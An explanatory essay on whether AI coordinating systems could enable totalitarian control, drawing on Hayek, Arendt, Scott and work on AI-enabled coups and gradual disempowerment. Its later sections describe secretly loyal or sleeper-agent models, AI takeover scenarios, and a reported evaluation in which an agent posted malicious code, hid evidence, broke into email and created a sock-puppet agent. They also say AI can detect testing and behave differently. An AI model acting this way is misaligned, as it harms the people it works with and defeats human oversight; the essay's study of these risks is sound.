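# Could AI that coordinates society become a means of totalitarian control?

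## What AI social coordination and totalitarian control mean

AI social coordination is the use of artificial intelligence to help large groups of people reach, choose or carry out joint decisions. A coordinating system might summarise what thousands of residents want from a new road, or check that the parties to an agreement keep it. Totalitarianism is rule that claims authority over all of life, permits no independent organisation and demands active conformity. Scholars developed most of the theory of totalitarianism to describe Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. A body strong enough to hold everyone to a shared plan might also be strong enough to rule them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers and ranks global problems, treats this as an unresolved trade-off, because the world may need international institutions with strong enforcement powers to solve its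 coordination problems, but a totalitarian actor could capture them.

### Coordination problems

In a coordination problem, people acting separately end up worse off than if they followed a shared plan. Suppose ten boats fish one lake, and each skipper chooses to make one or two trips a week. Fish get scarcer as more boats go out, so each trip brings in 25 crates minus one for every trip the fleet makes that week. If every boat goes out once, each skipper lands 15 crates. If one skipper then adds a second trip, the fleet makes 11 trips, and that skipper lands 28 crates while everyone else lands 14. Even when all the others go out twice, a skipper lands 10 crates by going twice and only 6 by going once. So every boat goes out twice, and each skipper makes twice as many trips to land 10 crates instead of 15.

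Explaining the arithmetic to the skippers would not help, because even one who understands it perfectly gains by making a second trip. An outside coordinator can help by penalizing that trip. The second trip gains a skipper at most 13 crates (28 minus 15), so a penalty of 14 crates makes one trip the better choice whatever the others do. If the penalty works, nobody is penalized and every boat lands 15 crates instead of 10.

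Some problems need much less. Suppose the same boats share a jetty with room for five, and the skippers only have to settle who lands in the morning and who in the afternoon. A published timetable is enough, because nobody gains by arriving when the jetty is full. An argument for AI coordination that rests on timetables therefore doesn't carry over to fisheries, where the plan has to be enforced. Enforcement doesn't require a ruler, since the skippers could vote for the penalty themselves and each lodge a deposit worth 14 crates.

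### Four powers

A coordinating system can have up to four powers: to advise, to mediate, to allocate and to enforce. Navigation apps advise drivers by showing them quicker routes. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, mediates by drafting statements intended to win wide agreement in a group. Kidney exchange programmes allocate organs by using matching algorithms to pair donors with patients they have never met. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can enforce an agreement by holding a deposit that a party automatically loses if it breaks the coded terms.

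On the lake, an adviser would forecast the catch, a mediator would draft a limit for the skippers to vote on, an allocator would assign the trips, and an enforcer would collect the penalty. These roles can overlap. If nearly every driver in a city follows one app, its advice determines which streets fill with traffic. Whoever allocates something people cannot do without can also enforce rules by withholding it.

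### Coercion and exit

Coercion means getting people to comply by force, or by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is coercing the victim, but an employer who offers wages for work ordinarily isn't coercing anyone, because a person who turns the job down is no worse off than before. Scott Anderson explains in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most philosophical work since a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick judges "worse off" against a baseline, the victim's situation before the demand. For someone facing a robber, the baseline might include what she expects, wants, or has a right to keep.

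Whether a coordinating system's terms are an offer or a threat can depend on the baseline. A system might give extra fishing quota to skippers who share their location data. While skippers can fish without the system, the extra quota is an offer. Once the system's permit is the only lawful way to fish, skippers who refuse to share their data lose their quota and are worse off than before, so the offer has become a threat even though the code is the same. The penalty on the lake is also a threat if the baseline is what skippers expect to keep. If the baseline is their rights, it might not be a threat, since skippers who lodged deposits under rules they voted for have arguably given up their right to the money if they break those rules. Coercion of this kind is ordinary (speeding fines are an example), so showing that a system coerces people does not show that it is totalitarian.

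Exit is the ability to leave a system without serious loss. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished it from voice, the attempt to change an organisation by complaint and persuasion. He thought people generally lose nothing by leaving unless loyalty holds them back, whereas voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. This fits a shopper changing brands, but people could lose far more by leaving a system that assigns jobs, housing or medical care than by complaining about it. The loss would grow as others joined and fewer people remained outside to deal with. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to Hirschman's argument, describes the loss of both options as a sign of oppression.

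### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

In her 1953 essay *Ideology and Terror*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarianism differs in kind from tyranny. A tyrant rules lawlessly in his own interest, and his frightened subjects keep some room to act. Totalitarian rulers claim to carry out a law of Nature or of History, expressed in the struggle of races or classes, and will sacrifice anyone's interests to it. Arendt considered terror the essence of totalitarian rule, and thought it became total only when no opposition was left to suppress. She compared terror to a "band of iron" that presses people together until they have no space to act independently.

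Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski offered something closer to a checklist in 1956. As Brooker, in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, sets it out, they identified totalitarian dictatorship by six features that support one another:

1. an ideology
2. a single party, typically led by one person
3. a terroristic police
4. a monopoly of communications
5. a monopoly of weapons
6. a centrally directed economy

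They used the list to classify more regimes as totalitarian than Arendt did. She counted only Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union with its Eastern European satellites. They also conceded that the features varied, since fascist regimes kept a form of private ownership, and that churches and universities could remain "islands of separateness" where a person might stay aloof.

The political scientist Juan Linz used the term "authoritarian" for a third kind of government, neither democratic nor totalitarian, which he knew from Franco's Spain. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, Linz and Stepan compare the types on four dimensions.

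| Dimension | Authoritarian rule | Totalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Limited in politics, often extensive in the economy and society | Almost none; the official party monopolises power |
| Ideology | Distinctive mentalities, but no elaborate guiding doctrine | An elaborate doctrine that promises a reachable utopia |
| Mobilisation | Little, except at some points in the regime's development | Extensive, through obligatory organisations; the regime decries private life |
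| Leadership | A leader or small group acting within ill-defined but fairly predictable limits | A leader with undefined limits, unpredictable to elites and everyone else |

Authoritarian governments generally need only passive acceptance, and they are much more common than totalitarian ones. Using a yearly survey of political rights and civil liberties from 1978 to 1987, Linz and Stepan found 125 countries that were not established democracies, only nine of which received the worst possible score every year. The other 116 would all have counted as authoritarian under the old three-way division. Linz and Stepan split that category further because they thought it too crowded to be useful. If that rough proportion is any guide, a government that abuses a coordinating system is more likely to be authoritarian than totalitarian.

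### Control without terror

An AI system that governed access to work and goods might never need a secret police. Whether its control could still be totalitarian depends on how central terror is to the definition. Arendt did not consider a regime without terror totalitarian. Friedrich and Brzezinski were more flexible. Brooker reports that they suggested police terror might fade as people absorbed it into habitual conformity and new generations grew up indoctrinated. Linz, in *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, rejects terror as a defining element. He defines totalitarianism by the complete organisation of political life and society, and cites Cuba and East Germany as evidence that it does not require terror on the Soviet scale.

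Linz's definition is better for judging new technology, because a definition that required camps and executions would exclude any system that obtained the same obedience by cutting off wages. But his cases do not show totalitarian rule without any terror. He notes that Cuba harshly punished former revolutionaries who became dissidents, and that mass emigration limited the scale of repression there, since some of those who might have resisted had left.

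A much older account involves almost no violence. In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville described in 1840 a form of oppression for which he thought "despotism" and "tyranny" were the wrong words. He pictured equal, isolated people absorbed in small pleasures and ruled by an immense guardian power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would supply their needs, manage their main concerns and cover society with a network of small, uniform rules. It would seldom force anyone to act but would constantly restrain them from acting, until they lost the habit of deciding for themselves. He thought elections would not cure this, because people who have given up governing their own affairs are unlikely to choose good governors. No earlier ruler had managed such control, he argued, because even Roman emperors, whose power was unchecked, lacked the information and administrative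 machinery to direct everyone's daily life.

Of all these accounts, Tocqueville's reads most like a description of a helpful AI planner. But it does not describe totalitarianism in Linz's sense, because Tocqueville's guardian is content for people to enjoy themselves at home, whereas a totalitarian party wants them at rallies. The remedies Tocqueville proposed were independent associations, a free press and courts open to even the humblest complainant, all of which a totalitarian regime tries to destroy or absorb.

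In *The Surveillance Threat Is Not What Orwell Imagined*, Shoshana Zuboff (2019), a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, locates the threat in private companies rather than the state. She calls their power "instrumentarian", meaning control through digital devices that record, predict and steer behaviour. In her account, totalitarian regimes used murder and terror to control people's thoughts as well as their actions, whereas instrumentarian power works whatever people believe, as long as their behaviour can be measured and adjusted. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game that sent players around real streets to find virtual creatures, while businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid for each visit it brought them.

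Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes this power as a new "species of coercion". By the baseline test that is the wrong word, since the game threatened nobody. "Manipulation" is closer, and it also damages exit and voice, because people can neither leave nor protest against an influence they have not noticed. It is less clear how strongly such methods steer people. Zuboff herself describes the effect of Facebook's experiment in spreading moods among its users as measurable but weak.

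### A test for coordinating systems

Mild despotism and instrumentarian power are both ways of losing freedom, and a society could suffer badly from either. Calling them totalitarian would still hide what separates them from Stalin's rule. Four questions keep the cases apart:

1. How much of life does the system reach?
2. What would happen to a person who refused to comply, or tried to leave?
3. Can people organise outside the system and against it?
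4. Must they take part and show support, or only keep out of the way?

A coordinating system is a means of totalitarian control if it governs most of life, deprives people who refuse or leave of something they cannot do without, leaves no room for independent organisation, and demands active conformity. The deprivation can come through terror, but also through loss of income or the right to travel. The second condition concerns what would happen to someone who refused, so a system can meet it even if people have stopped wanting to object. A system that punishes refusal and blocks opposition but leaves private life alone is authoritarian. One that runs most of life and breeds dependence without punishing anyone is Tocqueville's case. The penalty on the lake is coercive but not totalitarian, because it governs one activity and the skippers can campaign to abolish it. Whether a system meets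 the four conditions can change over time, and they apply equally to a government, a company or an AI system acting without human direction.

There are four main views on whether AI coordination would end up meeting that test. The first is that pursuing a single goal for everyone requires coercion, whoever does the planning. The second is that the danger lies in unchecked command over AI, whatever the AI was built for. Defenders of voluntary coordination expect AI to spread power, for instance through AI delegates that bargain or vote for individuals, while defenders of a central AI planner expect it to do more good than harm. The four sides disagree about what such a system would optimise and whether AI can gather and use the knowledge that human planners lacked. They also disagree about how far the record of Soviet and other planning applies, and whether dissent survives once people deliberate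 and work through these systems.

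## The view that pursuing one goal for everyone requires coercion

The best-known version of this view is in *The Road to Serfdom*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944). During the Second World War, many British intellectuals hoped to combine a planned economy with democracy, but Hayek argued that the combination would not last. He thought a government that directed a whole economy towards one goal would end up coercing its citizens, even if its leaders disliked coercion.

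### Hayek's argument

Hayek starts from the fact that people want different things. Nobody can weigh all of those wants, because even a wholly unselfish person knows about only a tiny fraction of the needs in a society. Phrases such as "the general welfare" obscure the disagreement and give an official no basis for deciding whether to spend a given sum on milk for children or on better wages for farm workers.

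In a market economy each household decides for itself what to give up for what. Planners who draw up a single plan have to make that decision for everyone, along with thousands of others, and their answers have to fit together. For that they need one complete ranking of every need of every person. No free society has such a ranking, because its members have never had to agree on so much.

Voting will not produce the ranking either. Hayek compares people who agree to have a plan, but not on its goals, to a group that commits to a journey before choosing a destination. Suppose three councillors all want a plan for their town's water. One would put farms first, another households and the third the fish in the river, and each would rather have no plan than a colleague's. Every plan then loses two to one against having none, although all three councillors favour planning. Amending a plan clause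 by clause doesn't help, because its parts have to fit together. Voters then lose patience with their parliament and want experts to take over. A parliament can safely leave a military campaign to a general because it has already chosen the goal, but experts who draw up an economic plan have to choose the goals too.

People who dislike the experts' ranking still have to follow it. Hayek argued that planners could not direct "only" economic life, as they often promised, because whoever controls the means controls the ends. Someone who wants to print a newspaper needs paper, and someone who wants to live near an ailing parent needs a job in the right town. If a single authority refuses them, they cannot try another supplier or employer as they could in a competitive economy. Hayek quotes Trotsky's remark that "opposition means death by slow starvation" where the state is the only employer.

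People work less efficiently when they obey grudgingly, so the planners also try to make them believe in the plan. Much of the planners' ranking of goals exists only in the plan's details, so a complaint about any detail can look like an attack on the whole. Facts that cast doubt on the plan also become sensitive, because people who doubt it will work put less effort into it. Hayek cites Sidney and Beatrice Webb, two British admirers of the Soviet system, who reported that Soviet enterprises considered it disloyal to publicly doubt a plan that was under way.

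He did not object to collective action as such. He accepted a guaranteed minimum income and thought the case for state help with insurance against sickness and accidents was very strong. People can act together wherever they agree, and they agree most easily on things that serve many purposes, such as a water main.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from disagreement to coercion. People often go along with decisions they voted against, and a compromise that everyone finds tolerable needs much less agreement than a complete ranking. Hayek's conclusion therefore depends on the plan covering nearly everything, so that people who lose under it cannot make up the loss elsewhere.

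### Blueprints and simplified societies

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion, relying less on economics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a central aim of his book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) was to explain the origin and nature of totalitarianism. Popper criticised attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, which he called utopian engineering. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, quotes his claim that this "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Sweeping change upsets many people at once, so the rulers have to ignore many complaints. Once this becomes a habit, they also miss the complaints that would have shown the plan was failing. Popper also thought that no rational method could settle which ideal society to aim for, so rival utopians would end up settling it by force.

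He preferred piecemeal engineering, which means tackling the worst present evils one at a time and checking the results. Piecemeal reforms could still be large, and his examples included health and unemployment insurance.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that officials can't tax, conscript or plan for people they can't count, so states gave their subjects fixed surnames, standard measures and registered plots of land. Scott called the result legibility. His model case is German forestry, in which officials replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species because these were easier to measure and harvest. The first crop grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth that kept the soil healthy.

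Scott applied the same idea to people. In Tanzania, President Julius Nyerere had promised that nobody would be forced into the new planned villages. In 1973 he made living in them compulsory, and officials moved at least five million people.

In Scott's account, legibility leads to disasters of this kind only when combined with planners who have great confidence in their designs, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. Democratic governments also keep land registers and censuses. Scott thought large companies simplify the world much as states do, which separates him from Hayek, who saw market competition as the main protection.

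### The argument applied to AI

None of the three was writing about AI, but their reasoning carries over to a coordinating system that allocates something scarce among people who disagree:

1. To compare one person's need with another's, the system has to use some set of weights.
2. Some people would have chosen different weights, and they gain by ignoring its decisions.
3. When they ignore its decisions, the system does worse on its objective, so measures that keep people in line improve its results.
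4. Public criticism encourages others to ignore the decisions, so discouraging criticism improves its results too.

Even if nobody wants power, the people who run the system, or the system itself, might adopt coercive measures simply because they work.

Each step of this argument can fail. A mediator that only looks for deals every party will accept doesn't need a common set of weights. An adviser can't enforce its advice, even if enforcement would be useful. Designers can also forbid some measures, even if those measures would advance the objective.

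Another of Hayek's arguments gets stronger as forecasts improve. His chapter on the rule of law contrasts general rules that people know in advance, which he compares to signposts, with orders for particular cases, which he compares to telling people which road to take. He thought lawmakers can be impartial only because they don't know whom a general rule will help. If a system can forecast what each household would lose under every possible rule, choosing a rule also means choosing the losers. Better AI would therefore make impartiality harder, though it might weaken his better-known claim, from a 1945 essay, that planners cannot gather the facts they need. Designers could partly restore impartiality by fixing the rules before anyone runs the household forecasts.

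### A town's water-sharing assistant

Imagine a town of 1,000 households that share a reservoir. In a dry summer it can supply 400,000 litres a day, but the households would like 500 litres each, or 500,000 in total. The council offers a free assistant that suggests a limit of 400 litres each and arranges swaps between households that need more or less on a given day.

Suppose use of the assistant is voluntary and 600 households join. If they keep to the limit while the other 400 still use 500 litres each, the town uses 440,000 litres, which is still too much. To close the gap alone, members would have to cut their use to 333 litres each. They are likely to resent that and to demand that everyone join. The council could avoid the demand by charging more for heavy use, which would affect every household whether or not it used the assistant.

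The council enrols everyone by default and lets people opt out. If 50 households opt out, the town uses 405,000 litres, and members could close the remaining gap by giving up about five litres each. This nearly solves the coordination problem without forcing anyone to take part.

Habit might move the town further toward coercion. Andrew Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, describes how an algorithm's recommendation can become the default and then the rule. Officials seldom override it, partly because their institution discourages them and partly because they have forgotten how. The council could guard against this by making it as easy to leave as to stay, and by having staff decide some cases without the assistant.

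The 50 households that opted out still use 500 litres each, and their neighbours can see their lawns. Although the amount of water is small, the unfairness is obvious, so the council makes enrolment a condition of connection to the mains. This turns the offer into a threat, as with the compulsory fishing permit.

Hayek's ranking problem also arises here. Previously, a market gardener or a family of seven could opt out if 400 litres was too little. Now that they can't, someone has to decide whether watering tomatoes matters more than filling a paddling pool, and write that into the assistant's weights. A legal right to a basic supply without enrolment would remove the worst of the threat. An expiry date would also help, because the council would have to vote again once the reservoir had refilled.

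**Automatic penalties.** When enrolled households go over their limit, warning letters work slowly and checking each case takes staff time, so the council lets the assistant cut a household's flow the next day. If it wrongly flags 1% of households each day, perhaps because a leaking pipe looks like overuse, it will cut the flow to ten innocent households a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. In the Netherlands, Sorota notes, automated tracking of welfare benefits led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The town could fine people instead of cutting their water, cap the fines, and hear appeals before a penalty takes effect.

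**Monitoring evasion.** Penalties give people a reason to hide how much water they use, for example by filling tanks at night, running a hose from next door or tampering with the meter. To catch them, the assistant needs more data, such as aerial photographs of gardens or the number of people sleeping in each house. If a residents' group opposed the limits and also published tips for getting round them, software that looks for links between known evaders would soon produce a list of the group's members.

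The council could instead tolerate some cheating. If evaders take 2% of the supply, or 8,000 litres a day, that is eight litres per household. A law restricting the assistant to meter readings would keep it away from the residents' group.

Even after the last step, this system isn't totalitarian, because it governs only one service and residents can still vote the council out. It would come much closer if one account also controlled electricity, housing and jobs, so that someone who organised against the water limits could lose their home. The town faced pressure towards coercion at every stage, but it could have stopped at the default by giving up about five litres per member. This suggests that pursuing one goal for everyone tends towards coercion, but that people can resist this tendency, often with little sacrifice, if they notice it early enough.

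### When an AI's constraints coerce its users

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if an AI's built-in constraints can coerce users who don't share the values behind them, the main coercer is the person or organisation that sets the constraints. The AI is only the means. They compare this to an abusive relationship in which one partner limits what the other can do with a bank account. By the same reasoning, if a town's AI assistant cuts off the water under a rule the council wrote, the council is mainly responsible.

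The main example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. Whether the refusal coerces its owner depends on the owner's alternatives. Someone who can easily use a different assistant, or walk to a shop, is no more coerced than a customer of a supermarket that stocks only vegan food. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, the owner may have no reasonable alternative. An argument that constraints could coerce people therefore does not show that they do.

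Steingrüber and Baum use a broader idea of coercion than the threat-based one, since they ask whether anything restricts people's freedom to act as they wish. For them, a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed raises the question of coercion even though it threatens nobody. The water assistant is coercive under both ideas once it becomes a condition of service, because refusing it then means losing the water supply.

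One remedy they suggest is to always have several AIs with different constraints available. That would work well for shopping but less well for sharing a reservoir. Residents could choose between assistants that gave different advice, but the residents would all draw on the same 400,000 litres, so someone would still have to decide how much they could use in total.

Another possible remedy is to let everyone affected decide the constraints together. Steingrüber and Baum raise a problem with this that closely resembles Hayek's. People who disagree deeply may be able to agree only on a bare minimum of constraints, which would be too few to regulate an AI effectively, and adding more again risks coercing those who object. They suggest combining expert judgement with public input and safeguards against AI monopolies.

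### Postwar Britain and Scandinavia

The Labour government that Britain elected in 1945 nationalised coal, the railways and other industries. It lost the 1951 election and left office. In his 1956 foreword to the American paperback edition of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek conceded that Britain had not come to resemble a totalitarian state, but denied that this refuted his argument. He pointed to an official survey from early 1947 in which the government promised that a democracy would not give up free choice of work in normal times. Six months later, the government took back the power to direct workers into jobs.

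Hayek's critics noted that the government never used the power. He thought it mattered anyway, because few people wait to be coerced once they know the authorities can coerce them. This is a fair point about threats, and it also applies to AI. If residents know that the assistant can cut off their water, a year without any cutoffs might only show how well the threat works. But a government that never uses such a power and then leaves office peacefully is very different from Stalin's.

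His other reply was that extensive government control changes people's character over one or two generations. Scandinavia is the better test of this claim because its welfare states grew for decades. *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* (Caldwell, 2010) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who noted in 1964 that most observers saw more political freedom in Scandinavia than in America. Libertarians had told him this freedom would not last, but he wrote that he was still waiting for their prediction to come true.

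Caldwell considers Hayek's warning about welfare states impossible to falsify, and thinks the question is still open. That seems too generous to Hayek, who gave a rough time limit that has passed without the Scandinavian countries losing their freedom. Hayek also suggested in 1944 that a state which directly controls more than half of national income indirectly controls almost all economic life, as he believed Germany's did by 1928. Swedish public spending was above half of national output by 1980, but much of that money went to people who could spend it as they liked, so the state controlled a smaller share than it spent.

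Caldwell's main defence is that Hayek's 1944 book argued against comprehensive planning under state ownership, which the Scandinavian countries never tried. British socialists were proposing large steps in that direction. The Labour Party endorsed nationalisation at its 1942 conference, and Benzecry, Jensen and Smith, in *The Socialists Hypotheses and the Road to Serfdom*, find that many of the socialists Hayek was answering thought government had to own or control key industries.

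Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, reports Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail's objection to this defence, which is that Hayek himself later applied his arguments to the welfare state. He also describes an early reply by Evan Durbin, a British socialist, who wrote in 1945 that planning did not have to mean fixing every quantity in advance. Durbin had in mind public corporations whose boards would ultimately answer to an elected parliament. Makovi responds that Hayek cared more about economic liberty than democracy, and thought every economic intervention takes some decisions away from individuals. That may be true, but it is a much weaker charge than totalitarianism.

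If Hayek's argument is read as a claim about comprehensive planning, the postwar record does not refute it but leaves it largely untested. Caldwell knows of no democratically elected government that has tried full state ownership, so nobody has seen a democracy follow the course Hayek described. The Soviet Union and its satellites fit his picture of life under a full plan, but their rulers did not come to power through free elections, so these cases cannot show that planning destroys democracy.

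A coordinating system that runs a single service, such as the water assistant, is much closer to a nationalised utility in postwar Britain than to a plan for the whole economy. Britain's nationalised utilities didn't lead to dictatorship. A system that allocated jobs, housing and credit according to one objective would be the kind of planner Hayek feared, whether a government or a company owned it.

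The postwar record is less reassuring about systems that decide each case separately, because welfare states relied heavily on general rules, such as a pension for everyone above a certain age, which people could know in advance and plan around. AI makes it easy to give each household its own order instead, and Hayek objected to planning largely because it relied on orders of that kind.

Separate systems could also merge without anyone choosing a comprehensive plan. Caldwell describes Hayek's worry, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), that reformers might create central planning by accident if each picked the most effective tool for their own purpose. A water company, a landlord and an employer would all find it easier to enforce their rules if they shared data and penalties. Scandinavia's welfare states expanded for decades without leading to central planning, which is a reason to doubt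 that the process is inevitable, although they never had software that could connect a family's water use to its tenancy.

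## The view that the danger is unchecked command over AI

The second view traces coercion to the chain of command rather than, as Hayek did, to the pursuit of a single goal. A system with a harmless purpose, such as sharing out a reservoir, can still become a means of control if one person can redirect it and nobody can refuse. For example, software that links a family's water use to its tenancy does little harm until somebody orders it to evict the family.

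Defenders of this view mostly write about AI in armies, police forces and ministries. They argue that rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and that AI could end this dependence by replacing those people. The bluntest version is in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a set of proposals from Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what it is supposed to do, would be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup.

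### Why rulers need other people

In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials tried to seize power. They included the head of the KGB and the ministers in charge of the army and the police, so on paper they commanded almost all the country's armed forces. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, announced that he was too ill to govern, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto one of the tanks and called for a general strike, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the republic's parliament. The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and several army commanders stalled or changed sides. After three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, the defence minister pulled the troops out, ending the coup after three days.

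Some of the officers who refused did so because they dreaded a massacre or doubted that the plotters would win, not because they were democrats. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains why doubts about who will win matter so much. He cites Naunihal Singh's argument in the book *Seizing Power* that soldiers hate fighting their own side and so tend to join whichever faction they expect to succeed.

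Suppose a capital has ten battalions, and nine of the commanders dislike the plotters. The plotters control only the tenth battalion and the radio station, and they announce on air that the whole army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, each of the nine commanders may assume that the other eight have agreed, and won't want to fight the rest of the army alone. All nine stay in barracks, and the coup succeeds with a tenth of the army. In Moscow the plotters failed to silence Yeltsin, so their claim to be in charge was never convincing.

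Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, because Hitler and Stalin found millions of people who were willing to work for them or too frightened to refuse. But refusal stops some attempts to seize power. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. Officials can also obstruct a ruler by working slowly.

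### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they identify three risk factors.

One risk is that leaders replace their staff with AI systems that obey them alone. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a government buys military robots in a hurry because tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. As a result, some of the robots would carry out an illegal order that a human soldier might have refused. A general strike like the one Yeltsin called for might not help, because the new rulers could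 replace the strikers with AI as well.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the generation after that, and eventually some of them would be running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although only as demonstrations. Davidson told AXRP that a secretly loyal 10% of military AI systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing when it was unclear who was in charge. Designing military AI to be cautious in a crisis would therefore make such a coup easier.

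The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that outperforms the best human strategists, hackers and weapons designers. A president who could consult such systems while the opposition couldn't would have a large advantage in an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one. Davidson considers such a coup more plausible in a mature democracy than a military one. His example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020.

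All three factors assume AI far beyond what existed in early 2025, and the first two also require governments to give it real authority. Armed forces have begun to use AI models. Forethought cites reports that the US military used Claude, a model developed by the American company Anthropic, in its raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in the war with Iran. But a soldier can still decline to fire at a target that a model suggests, so the argument applies fully only once machines do the soldier's job too.

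### How people could lose influence without a coup

Rulers could also stop needing people without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly produce what ordinary people want to buy. Governments likewise need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, several changes could reinforce one another:

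1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and firms that hold back lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. Households have less influence over what firms produce, and taxes on AI profits pay for more of the government's budget.
3. The companies that profit spend some of the money on lobbying and persuasion, which makes it easier to replace more people.
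4. A government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to educate them or respect their rights, and less to fear if they protest.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from households. A general strike that halves what households pay would cost it 40% of its revenue, so it would have to negotiate. If AI companies later supply 90% of the revenue, the same strike would cost it only 5%.

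Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and do most of the country's work, so their state has not lost the dependence on citizens that the argument is about.

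An obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would keep people fed, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on them. Someone whose whole income came from one government account would be in the position Trotsky described, where opposing the state means starving.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might end up in a new form of totalitarian system, but it is doubtful that such a system would meet the four conditions used here. Totalitarian parties demanded rallies and enthusiasm partly because they needed workers and soldiers who believed in the cause. A state that needed no workers or soldiers would have little reason to demand either, and might neglect people instead. Neglect could be just as deadly, since AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

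It might also be hard to tell who was in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, ministers and voters could keep making decisions that no longer had much effect.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that nothing interrupts the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who lose their jobs would still have votes for a while, and could use them to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition between firms and between states would punish any country that did so. A country could still resist, though, and governments often accept economic costs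 when enough voters are angry.

### How an AI system could take power itself

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto at the invitation of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would have no more chance than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

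Developers don't intend to build such systems. As Field (2026) summarises the lectures in *'Sock puppets'*, the difficulty is that training rewards a model for getting high scores, which is not the same as teaching it to help people. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. When the software's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

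That last trick resembles the announcement from the captured radio station, because it made one person believe that others already agreed. Christiano expects a more capable system to use such methods on a larger scale. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, people might not know whether they were watching an AI out of control or a government abusing its power, whereas the Alpha officers knew who was giving them orders.

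An AI in this position would still need people's help at first, so they would have some chance to refuse. A coordinating system that already assigned jobs and housing would reduce that chance, because it could reward those who helped and penalise those who didn't. Testing might not reveal the problem in time because, according to Christiano, AI systems can recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. He wants companies to stop training bigger models until they have reliable ways to slow down later.

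### Estimates of the risk

80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, a regime that dominates the world and lasts indefinitely, at "much less than 1%" and notes that others have gone as high as 5%. In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He acknowledged that this involved guesswork.

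No such regime has ever existed, so these figures rest on judgements about whether technology would remove the things that have ended totalitarian regimes. Most of those regimes lasted no more than a few decades, and 80,000 Hours lists internal resistance, war and the death of the dictator as the things that ended them. AI surveillance might weaken resistance, although how much is an empirical question. A large lead in military AI might protect a regime from foreign enemies. Forethought suggests that a ruler could leave AI systems to pursue his goals long after his death. The 80,000 Hours author thinks these developments are possible but unlikely to occur together, partly because other people would be using AI too.

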